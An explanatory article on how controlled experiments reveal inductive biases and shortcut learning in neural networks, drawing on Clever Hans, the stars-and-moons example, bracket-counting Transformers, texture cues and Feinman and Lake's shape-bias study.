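# Controlled experiments for identifying inductive biases and shortcut learning in neural networks

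## What are inductive biases and shortcuts, and why does a test score not reveal them?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers called weights. Nobody writes down the rule it learns, and more than one rule usually fits the examples. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner adopt one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. A shortcut is a rule the designers did not intend, which succeeds on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Researchers study both with controlled experiments in which they change one condition of training, hold the rest fixed, and observe how the network treats inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers. The same problem arose earlier in research on animals, and is popularly called the Clever Hans effect after a horse in one of those studies.

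### Training and testing

A network that sorts pictures into two categories is trained on pictures that researchers have labelled with the correct category. Its weights start at random values. The network makes a prediction for a picture, a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and a procedure called the optimiser shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, most predictions on the training pictures are correct.

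A large network can do well on its training pictures simply by memorising them, so researchers split their data at random before training and hold one part back. The test score is the network's accuracy on the held-out part, and a good score shows that the network has done more than memorise. Because the split is random, both parts have the same source and the same statistical make-up, so this is called same-distribution testing ("i.i.d." in the technical literature). In changed-distribution testing ("out-of-distribution", or "o.o.d."), the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures.

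In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing on pictures without it.

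At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A cue is any property of the input that helps predict the answer, so shape, size and position are all cues. The network had learned the position rule, which fit the training data as well as the shape rule that most people would have used.

### Why data alone never settle the rule

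The stars and moons example is contrived, but the difficulty is general. Suppose only eight pictures are possible and a learner has seen the labels of five. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the other three, and each corresponds to a rule that fits all five examples perfectly. For any one unseen picture, four of those rules label it a star and four label it a moon, so a learner with no reason to favour some rules over others could do no better than guess at random. There are vastly more than eight possible real images, so the number left unseen is always enormous.

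Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a smaller illustration in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess what other strings are valid. One guesses "3,4 -> 5", having read the example as a run of consecutive numbers. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both guesses are consistent with the single example they were given.

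The two learners differ in their inductive bias. Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980, as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples themselves. The term is neutral here, since a learner needs some bias to generalise at all. The useful question is which biases it has and whether they suit the task.

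The definition of a shortcut involves a judgement. Geirhos and colleagues start with every possible rule, keep those that fit the training data, and then keep those that also pass a test on data from the same distribution. Some of the remaining rules still work when conditions change in ways the designers care about, and the rest are shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. Position is a poor way to recognise a moon in a drawing, but in ordinary photographs the sky tends to be at the top and the sofa at the bottom, so a network that ignored position would lose useful evidence.

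The mismatch can cause harm outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from the hospital alone.

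### Built-in and acquired biases

Part of a network's bias exists before it has seen any data, and some of that comes from its architecture, the way its units connect. Convolutional networks, for many years the standard design for images, slide small grids of weights called filters across the whole picture, so the same filter is applied to an object wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that this design would prevent a network from using position as a shortcut in the stars and moons example.

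Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) found in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that this claim is too strong. A filter is usually centred only on pixels inside the image, so fewer of its weights are applied to pixels near the border than to pixels in the middle. Along one row, a filter five pixels wide covers an interior pixel five times but the outermost pixel only three times. This small difference lets training produce filters that respond to a pattern at the bottom of an image but miss the same pattern at the top.

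To measure the effect, Kayhan and van Gemert made pictures of a red block and a green block on a black background and had networks report which block was on the left. The correct answer didn't depend on the blocks' height, but in the training pictures both blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped it. They trained four-layer convolutional networks that differed only in how they treated the edges, using the same pictures for all of them, and trained each one ten times from different random starting weights.

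| Treatment of the edges | Same arrangement | Swapped arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual: filter centre stays on real pixels | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Extended: every filter weight passes over every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so a score of 8.4% means that the first network followed height nearly all the time, even though height gave the wrong answer. The second network could not use height and had to use the colours. Yet the first network scored ten percentage points higher on the same-distribution test, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it. This task is tiny and artificial, but it isolates the effect of architecture. Both networks had the same data, and a detail of the architecture decided which rule each one learned.

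The choice of optimiser is also a source of bias. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers compare optimisers mostly by speed and overlook that different ones reach different solutions. In one demonstration, a small network was trained on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, using three optimisers and the same starting weights. The network trained with an optimiser called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than the other two, and it represented what it had learned in fewer dimensions of its internal activity. The paper offers such cases more as illustrations of its argument than as measurements, and this one concerns forgetting, not shortcuts. The loss function is another source of bias. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the one most common in classification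 encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Other biases come from data. Most large models today go through pretraining, a long first round of learning on a broad body of text or images, before they are trained on a particular task. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from a network trained from scratch. For example, small networks that start from random weights often rely on shallow rules of thumb, while pretrained language models can pick up an abstract rule from a handful of examples. A bias found in a finished model may therefore come from its design or from its pretraining data, and researchers have to vary the training to tell which, because testing the finished model alone will not separate the two.

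Definitions differ on whether training data is a source of inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues count it as one, along with architecture, loss function and optimiser. Mitchell's definition excludes the examples the learner is currently generalising from. The two views are compatible if the excluded data are only the examples for the task at hand, and everything the network learned earlier counts as part of the learner.

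### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse in Berlin named Hans, who answered questions by tapping his hoof. Hans appeared to add, read German, name musical notes and know the calendar. In September 1904, a commission that included a veterinarian and a circus manager correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then worked out what the horse was doing, and described how in *Clever Hans* (1907).

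Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he held up numeral cards that no person present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so fatigue or stubbornness could not explain the difference. These results ruled out reading and arithmetic. Hans was picking up information from the people around him, though not necessarily from the questioner. He got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper was standing by and knew those dates.

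Next came the matter of when the help arrived. Hans answered just as well if the questioner never spoke the question, or even thought it, so the signal had to come during the tapping. To find the sense involved, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which it could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which it could not. (In 11 more, nobody could be sure.)

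A control that only partly removes a cue can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion, as nearly happened in an earlier test in which Hans wore smaller blinders. The horse kept straining to look around them, and in 39 of the 108 trials the observers could not tell whether he had managed to. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that the horse did not need his eyes to answer.

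Hearing was easier to rule out, because Hans still answered correctly when the questioner stayed silent. By then Pfungst had spotted the signal while watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose, a check that some later critics have wrongly said he never made. When he bent forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst reports 26 trials of this sort with similar results. They are the strongest evidence in the book because they show that Hans followed the cue even when it led to a wrong answer.

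Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the name. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses "Clever Hans effect" for models that reach high accuracy through a shortcut without learning a valid way to solve the task, and notes that such models are common in medicine. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) says that large pretrained models can also rely on shortcuts.

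Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were using the smell of the paint, and they lost their apparent ability to distinguish the colours once the experimenters controlled for smell. The evidence is much thinner than for Hans. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, reconfirmed by email in 2019, and The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the same article, adds only that the experiment took place in a laboratory at Oxford. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its performance. That is a sensible warning, but a shortcut that could explain a score may not be the actual explanation. Pfungst needed several hundred trials to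 show that one did explain Hans's performance.

### Two rules, one score

The questioner at von Osten's exhibitions usually knew the answer, so the horse would tap the same number of times whether it worked out the sum or just tapped until the questioner's head jerked. More exhibitions would have added to the horse's reputation without showing which of the two it was doing.

The same holds for networks. A rule's score is the share of test items on which its answer matches the label. If the two rules, *f* and *g*, give the same answer on every test item, they match the label on exactly the same items, so their scores are equal whatever the labels are and however many items the test contains. A larger test from the same source does not help tell the rules apart if the cues always occur together in that source.

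Real data usually include a few items where the cues point to different answers, such as a cow standing on a beach instead of on grass. But if the two rules disagree on 1% of the items, their scores can differ by at most one percentage point, and a network that follows the shortcut can still score higher if it makes slightly fewer errors on the other items. Researchers disagree about how much benchmark scores are worth despite this. A network's answers can show which rule it has learned only on inputs where *f* and *g* differ, and a random split of the original data contains few or none of those.

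## How is a controlled experiment on a network's biases designed?

Researchers write down two or more rules that a network might learn, build a training set consistent with all of them, and test the trained network on inputs for which the rules predict different outputs. They usually have to create these test inputs. To find out what leads a network to learn one rule over another, they train more networks with a single condition changed, such as the number of layers or the reliability of a cue. They also repeat each version with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

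### An example with brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The networks could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string (()) passes both rules, ((() fails both, and )( passes only the counting rule.

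Half of the training strings satisfied both the nesting rule and the counting rule, and half satisfied neither, so either rule gave a perfect score in training. The final test had 1,000 strings like )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network that checks nesting rejects all of them, and a network that counts accepts all of them.

Every network scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kind. On the final test, where rejecting a string counted as correct, 66 of the 270 networks scored exactly 0%, so they were counting, and 28 scored 90% or more. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (units that pick out parts of the input) in each layer, and weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. The number of heads had no significant effect, but the number of layers had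 a large effect. Of the 66 networks that scored 0%, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two.

Another 18 networks scored about 55%, which is close to chance, but their answers to individual strings were nearly identical. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. They seem to have fallen back on it only for unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues had designed the test to separate two other rules, and found this third one because they compared the networks' answers string by string.

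### Tying and tilting the cues

Pictures, like the bracket strings, can be chosen so that two rules fit the training data equally well. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, describe a training set in which every object is either a green diamond labelled "dax" or a purple circle labelled "fep". Colour and shape therefore predict the label equally well. The test object is a green circle, which never appears in training. A network that answers "dax" is using colour, and one that answers "fep" is using shape. Bias is measured as the share of "dax" answers minus one half, so it runs from −0.5 (always shape) to 0.5 (always colour). *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) uses a similar design with sequences of symbols, where a rule based only on position gets every training sequence right but fails on the test sequences.

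Researchers can also control how often a cue agrees with the correct label in the training data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added textures to pictures of objects, with one texture for each class. They set the match probability *p*, the share of training pictures in which the texture agrees with the correct label. In the remaining pictures, the texture came from another class.

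The match probability determines how much information the texture carries about the label. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among *K* equally common classes has log₂ *K* bits. For someone who knows the texture, one class has probability *p*, and the other *K* − 1 classes share the remaining 1 − *p* equally. The uncertainty that remains is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)). Subtracting this from log₂ *K* gives the information in the cue:

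I = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1))

With ten classes, the formula gives these values:

| Match probability *p* | Information in the cue (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 |
| 0.95 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 3.32 |

With ten classes, a texture unrelated to the label still matches it one time in ten, so the cue is uninformative at *p* = 0.1, not at *p* = 0. The information it carries does not grow linearly with *p*. At *p* = 0.5 the cue carries less than a quarter of the maximum, and raising *p* from 0.75 to 1 adds almost as much information as raising it from 0.1 to 0.75. The information at a given *p* also depends on the number of classes. At *p* = 0.5, a cue carries 0.74 bits with ten classes and none with two.

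*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives an exact condition for when a simple linear classifier takes a shortcut. The classifier has one intended cue and one shortcut cue, both of which are sometimes wrong. The training data favour the shortcut exactly when it agrees with the labels more often than the intended cue does, because following it then produces fewer training errors. Networks trained on images can take the shortcut even when it is much less reliable than the intended cue. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, the object always agreed with the label and the texture did so only 75% of the time, yet the networks followed the texture in about three quarters of the test pictures where the two disagreed.

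A single figure doesn't always describe the tilt adequately. If half of the purple objects are circles and none of the green ones are, the correlation between colour and shape is 0.58. It is also 0.58 if 79% of the purple objects and 21% of the green ones are circles, but the network sees green circles only in this second case. Dasgupta and colleagues found that training sets with equal correlations could lead to quite different answers on the test object. They argue for controlling how often each combination of cues appears. In their experiments they also kept the two classes equal in size and the total number of examples constant.

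### Matched, conflict and suppression tests

A matched test draws from the same distribution as the training data, so it keeps the link between cues and answers. It checks whether the network has learned the task at all.

In a conflict test, two cues point to different answers. Kayhan and van Gemert's swapped blocks were a conflict test, and so were the trials in which Pfungst stayed bent forward past the right number. Conflict accuracy is the share of answers that agree with the intended cue, and the cue-choice rate is the share that agree with the misleading one. With only two classes the two measures add up to 100%, but with ten classes a network can give an answer that neither cue supports. In one of Park and colleagues' conditions, where the texture had been uninformative in training, conflict accuracy was only 30.5%, but the texture-choice rate was only 6.8%. The other 63% of answers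 matched neither the object nor the texture, so the low accuracy mostly reflected poor object recognition rather than use of the shortcut.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle both images and text. Each cue in an image supports a different class, and the model has to give a single answer. If its answers consistently follow one cue, the model is biased toward that cue. This forced choice shows which cue the model favors, but not whether it could classify the image using the other cue alone.

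In a suppression test, researchers weaken or remove one cue and measure the loss of accuracy. Pfungst's blinders were an example. Park and colleagues suppressed each cue in turn. They removed the texture to test whether the object alone was enough to determine the answer. To test whether the texture alone was enough, they blurred and faded the object, then mixed it at 10% with 90% texture. They describe the second test as approximate because they had no outlines for cutting the objects out of the photographs.

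A network may follow texture whenever it is present and still recognise the object when texture is removed, so the conflict and suppression tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network. In suppression tests, removing a cue also makes images unlike those in training, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. In conflict tests, it is hard to separate the cues cleanly, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "textures" in the best-known set of these images also contained pieces of outline.

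### Controls

A trained network's preference may not come from its training. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, studied shape bias, the tendency to group or name objects by shape rather than colour or texture. They trained small networks to name artificial objects whose names depended only on shape. They then presented a new object along with three others, which matched it in shape, colour and texture respectively. They treated the object that produced the most similar activity inside the network as the network's choice.

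Feinman and Lake first ran this test on untrained networks. When the objects were simple strings of ones and zeros, an untrained network chose shape 35% of the time, colour 33% and texture 32%, so any strong preference for shape in a trained network had to come from training. Pictures were harder to balance because an untrained network already favoured shape when texture was part of the ordinary colour image. Feinman and Lake therefore moved texture into a separate channel, but the untrained network still chose texture only 20% of the time.

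Skipping this control can lead to the wrong conclusion. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares activity in several networks with scans of people's brains. In the earliest visual areas, an untrained network's activity resembled the scans more closely than that of a network trained with backpropagation. Someone who tested only the trained network might have attributed the resemblance to learning.

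A second control is to balance the cues. For each training set, Feinman and Lake generated the same number of shapes, colours and textures and used each of them equally often. The cues differed only in that shape corresponded to the names. Park and colleagues worried that their networks might be recognising textures by colour rather than pattern, so in one check they gave the texture random colours in every image, and the results barely changed.

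Feinman and Lake also reversed the task by making names depend on colour. The networks then developed a colour bias, so their design did not force them to favour shape. But they needed less training data to develop the colour bias than the shape bias, which suggests that colour was the easier cue in those pictures.

A larger training set often means more weight updates, so changing the number of categories or examples may also change the length of training. Longer training alone can change the rule a network follows. For example, many of Li and colleagues' one-layer counting networks appeared to go through a phase of classifying unfamiliar strings by their first bracket. Li and colleagues therefore trained every network on the same total of 1 million strings, showing 200,000 different strings five times each.

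Feinman and Lake used smaller batches (the groups of examples a network processes before each update) for smaller training sets. With their settings, any set of up to 160 examples produces about five updates per pass through the data, or 1,000 over the 200 passes. But researchers cannot hold every total fixed at once. Two hundred passes through 12 examples present 2,400 objects to the network, while 200 passes through 160 present 32,000. Researchers have to decide which total is most likely to matter and report which one they fixed.

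A network might also avoid a shortcut only because it has learned very little. To check this, Park and colleagues compared classifiers with nearly the same matched accuracy. In one pair, the texture matched the label in half of the first classifier's training examples and in all of the second's. Their matched accuracies were 89.4% and 89.1%, but their conflict accuracies were 72.5% and 3.7%.

### Why one training run is not enough

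Two networks with the same design, data and settings can still learn different rules. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

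McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread in a language experiment. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On the matched test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

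One shortcut in this task is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for it with pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the right answer is no. Accuracy on these swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 runs. A researcher who had trained BERT only once could have concluded, depending on the run, that it ignores who did what to whom or that it usually gets this right. Most of the variation was in the group of test sentences that included the swaps, and results on the other five main groups were fairly steady.

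Later work suggests that these runs reached different solutions rather than noisy versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among the same 100 runs, those that relied on word overlap and those that used grammar had settled in separate regions of low loss.

Otherwise identical runs tend to differ most when a network has barely enough data to learn a rule. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), which studies models that generate new examples, reports three runs in one such setting. Two learned the rule, and the third began to memorise its training data instead. On an easier version of the task, all the runs learned the rule at about the same time.

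Three runs are therefore not many, because if a setting produces each of two rules half the time, all three runs will agree by chance in one experiment out of four. Ten runs will all agree in only about one out of 500. It is also better to report the full distribution of scores than just the mean. If half the runs score 0% on a conflict test and half score 100%, the mean of 50% doesn't describe any of them.

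### Planted shortcuts as a check on explanation methods

Researchers can try to examine what a network uses to reach its answers, instead of testing the answers themselves. For images, explanation methods usually produce a map that highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most to the answer. Such a map is hard to check because nobody knows what the network really relied on. Researchers can plant a shortcut to create a case where they do know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure for text by Bastings and colleagues, in which researchers add a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained network uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks that word near the top.

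A method can pass this check for the wrong reason. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

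Five popular explanation methods highlighted the watermark in these networks, but they also highlighted it in the other networks, including those trained without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar maps. If Clark and colleagues had tested only the first group of networks, the methods would have looked successful.

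Other checks have found different failures in explanation methods. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four rates and measured how much importance explanation methods gave to the real content of the pictures. That importance should fall as a network comes to depend on the shortcut, but for one method it rose sharply on photographs of faces. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional methods failed to expose small patches that acted as shortcuts. They propose tracing each answer back to specific regions of specific training images.

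Some researchers also use explanations during training, penalising a network when its explanation map highlights the wrong part of the picture. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this stops a network from using a shortcut. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 during training. They tested the networks with the shortcut assigned at random, and also with only the clothing or only the shortcut visible. With the coloured square, the standard image network did better on the shortcut alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the label only half the time in training.

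Training on the maps raised the share of highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy with random shortcuts by no more than 1.6 points. A simpler method, which added training pictures that showed only the clothing, improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on this same random-shortcut test, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. The simpler method worked best against the coloured square and the most reliable backgrounds, which disappear when everything except the clothing is masked. It worked less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

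## What happens when only the number of categories and examples is varied?

Feinman and Lake trained small networks to name objects by shape and measured how much training they needed before they also matched unfamiliar kinds of objects by shape. The training sets varied in the number of categories (*N*) and the number of examples per category (*K*). Twelve examples were enough when the objects were simple strings of digits, and 48 were enough when they were pictures. The task, tests and standard for success came from an experiment on toddlers.

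### Four new words for toddlers

When an adult points to an unfamiliar object and calls it a "dax", a three-year-old will usually call other objects of that shape daxes too, whatever their colour or material. *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) tested whether children acquire this shape bias by learning names. Eight 17-month-olds, an age at which children do not yet show the bias reliably, were taught four invented names: "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Another eight had no training. Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. In weekly play sessions over seven weeks, each child in the trained group played with each pair for five minutes while an experimenter named both objects at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape,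 said that it was not a wif (or whichever name the pair had), and put it away.

In week 8, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child for another. The child chose from three unfamiliar objects, one matching the example in shape, one in colour and one in texture. This tested first-order generalisation, which means applying a known name to new members of a known category. The trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and the untrained children 36%, when guessing would give 33%.

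In week 9 the name, the example and all the shapes, colours and textures were new. A child who still chooses by shape has made a second-order generalisation, which means learning something about names in general, beyond what a wif looks like. The trained children chose the shape match 70% of the time and the untrained children 34%. According to their parents, the trained children had also learned about 41 new object names at home since the study began, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups learned similar numbers of other words.

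A second experiment, with 24 children, examined which parts of the training mattered. One group repeated the original training, slightly shortened. Another played with the same pairs of objects but never heard them named. The third learned names for two categories based on colour and two based on texture. All three groups learned their own categories, choosing the right match in 62% to 67% of first-order trials, but only the first group chose new objects by shape (65%, against 32% and 34%). Apparently the children needed to hear names that consistently followed one property. The percentages are rough because each group had only eight children. Nearly the same training gave 88% on the first-order test in the first experiment and 66% in the second.

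### The same lesson for a network

In their first experiment, Feinman and Lake replaced the toys with strings of 60 ones and zeros, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. For each training set, they generated *N* random patterns of each kind and used every pattern *K* times. They gave objects with the same name the same shape pattern and shuffled the colour and texture patterns. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units and one output for each name. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each combination of *N* and *K*.

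They could not ask a network for "another teema", because it had no output for a name it had never learned. Its choice among the three candidates was therefore the one whose hidden-layer activity was most similar to the example's. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activities, **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity between two objects equals 1 when they activate the same units in the same proportions and 0 when they activate entirely different units. Each network did 1,000 trials. Feinman and Lake counted a score of 0.7 on the second-order test, about what the toddlers reached, as a substantial shape bias.

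A network can pass this test with patterns it has never seen because only the shape digits predict the name, so training strengthens the connections from those digits. Feinman and Lake also used a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, and training does little to counteract it for the connections from the colour and texture digits. The hidden layer should therefore end up responding mostly to the shape digits, whatever pattern they hold. Feinman and Lake checked this by flipping the digits of a new object a few at a time, and found that changes to its shape altered the hidden activity much more than changes to its colour. They report that the penalty was critical when the training set was small, so the thresholds they found depend partly on the penalty as well as on the data.

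The second experiment used pictures of random polygons, 200 pixels on each side, and a small convolutional network. This is a harder problem because no particular group of inputs stands for shape. The network has to extract it from the arrangement of the pixels, and each polygon also appeared in slightly different positions. These are the points at which Feinman and Lake report that the networks reached the threshold:

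| Objects | Categories (*N*) | Examples of each (*K*) | Total | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit strings | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Digit strings | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Pictures | 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.70 |
| Pictures | 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.75 |
| Pictures | 32 | 3 | 96 | 0.74 |

An untrained network chose the shape match in 38% of trials with pictures, about the same as with digit strings. In both experiments, the networks needed less data to pass the first-order test than the second-order test.

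### More categories or more examples?

The table contains only two comparisons with equal totals, and in both the set with more categories scored higher. Each score is an average over ten runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.75 could be partly chance. There is, however, a theoretical reason to expect this result.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) explain second-order generalisation with bags of marbles in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. Suppose you have opened twenty bags and found each to be all black or all white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would probably bet that the rest are black, because you have learned that bags tend to be uniform in colour. In the same way, a child who has learned that categories tend to be uniform in shape needs only one example of a new category to infer the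 shape of the others.

A number α in their model describes how mixed the bags tend to be. When α is close to 0, each bag has a single colour, and when α is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the whole stack. If black and white are equally common overall, and the first marble from a bag is black, the probability that the second is also black is

P = (1 + α/2) / (1 + α)

This is 1 when α = 0, 0.75 when α = 1, and close to 0.5 when α is very large. The learner has to infer α from the bags already opened.

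Suppose now that the learner can draw 64 marbles in total, and that every bag is in fact uniform. We can compare how strongly different ways of drawing them favour α = 0 over α = 1:

- With two marbles from each of 32 bags, the second marble matches the first every time. That has probability 1 if α = 0 but only 0.75³² if α = 1, so the evidence favours uniform bags by about 10,000 to 1.
- With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the same calculation gives only about 25 to 1. After a run of black marbles from one bag, another black one is likely under either value of α, so it adds little information.
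- With one marble from each of 64 bags, the learner never sees two marbles from the same bag and learns nothing about whether bags are mixed.

Kemp and colleagues therefore predict that, for a fixed total, the best way to teach a shape bias is to give two examples each of as many categories as possible. Their model showed a preference for shape on both tests when they gave it descriptions of the toddlers' eight training objects. The model doesn't explain why the toddlers who heard no names failed the second-order test, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that those children may not have realised each pair was meant to be a category.

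Chance associations may also make small numbers of categories less useful. With two categories of three objects each, and two colours used three times each, colour always matches the name for at least four of the six objects. In one shuffle out of ten it matches for all six, and nothing in the training data then favours shape over colour. With 12 objects, colour matches every name in one shuffle out of 462 if there are two categories, and in one out of 15,400 if there are four.

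The picture network fits the prediction less well. With three examples per category, it needed 32 categories to reach the threshold, twice the total that was enough with six or twelve examples. A likely reason is that Kemp and colleagues' model receives shape as a ready-made value, such as "shape 3", so it can immediately match objects of the same shape. A network that starts from pixels must also learn what makes two shapes the same, and more examples of each shape should help.

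The variety of examples may matter as well as their number. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) compared uniform training sets with "lumpy" ones, which contained many different views of a few individuals, such as particular dogs, and fewer pictures of the others. The lumpy sets, modelled on what infants see, led to better recognition of new individuals in every case. This was a first-order test, so it does not show whether lumpy sets would also help a network acquire a shape bias.

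### What the thresholds depend on

Feinman and Lake trained their networks on names that followed shape perfectly. They therefore taught the networks a shape bias, just as Smith and colleagues taught it to the toddlers, rather than showing that networks discover one unprompted. They found that a network needs few examples to extend what it has been taught to new categories.

The colour control shows how much the number of pictures needed depends on the cue. When the names followed colour instead, the picture network scored 0.73 on the second-order test with two categories and three examples of each, or six pictures, compared with 48 for shape. First-order and second-order generalisation also developed together, whereas with shape the second-order kind took more data. Feinman and Lake explain that a single pixel is enough to identify an object's colour. The first-layer filters fit this explanation,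 since they treated red, green and blue alike in a network trained on shape but not in one trained on colour.

Giving texture its own channel in the pictures may also have affected the thresholds. Feinman and Lake defend this choice on the grounds that the toddlers could also feel the objects, which gave them a separate source of information about texture. But the untrained network chose colour 42% of the time and seldom chose texture, so shape competed mainly with colour. In natural photographs, all three cues share the same channels, and networks trained on such photographs may rely on the cues quite differently.

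Extra training does not explain the thresholds, because Feinman and Lake used batch sizes that kept the number of weight updates about the same across all the sets of digit strings in the table, and across all the sets of pictures.

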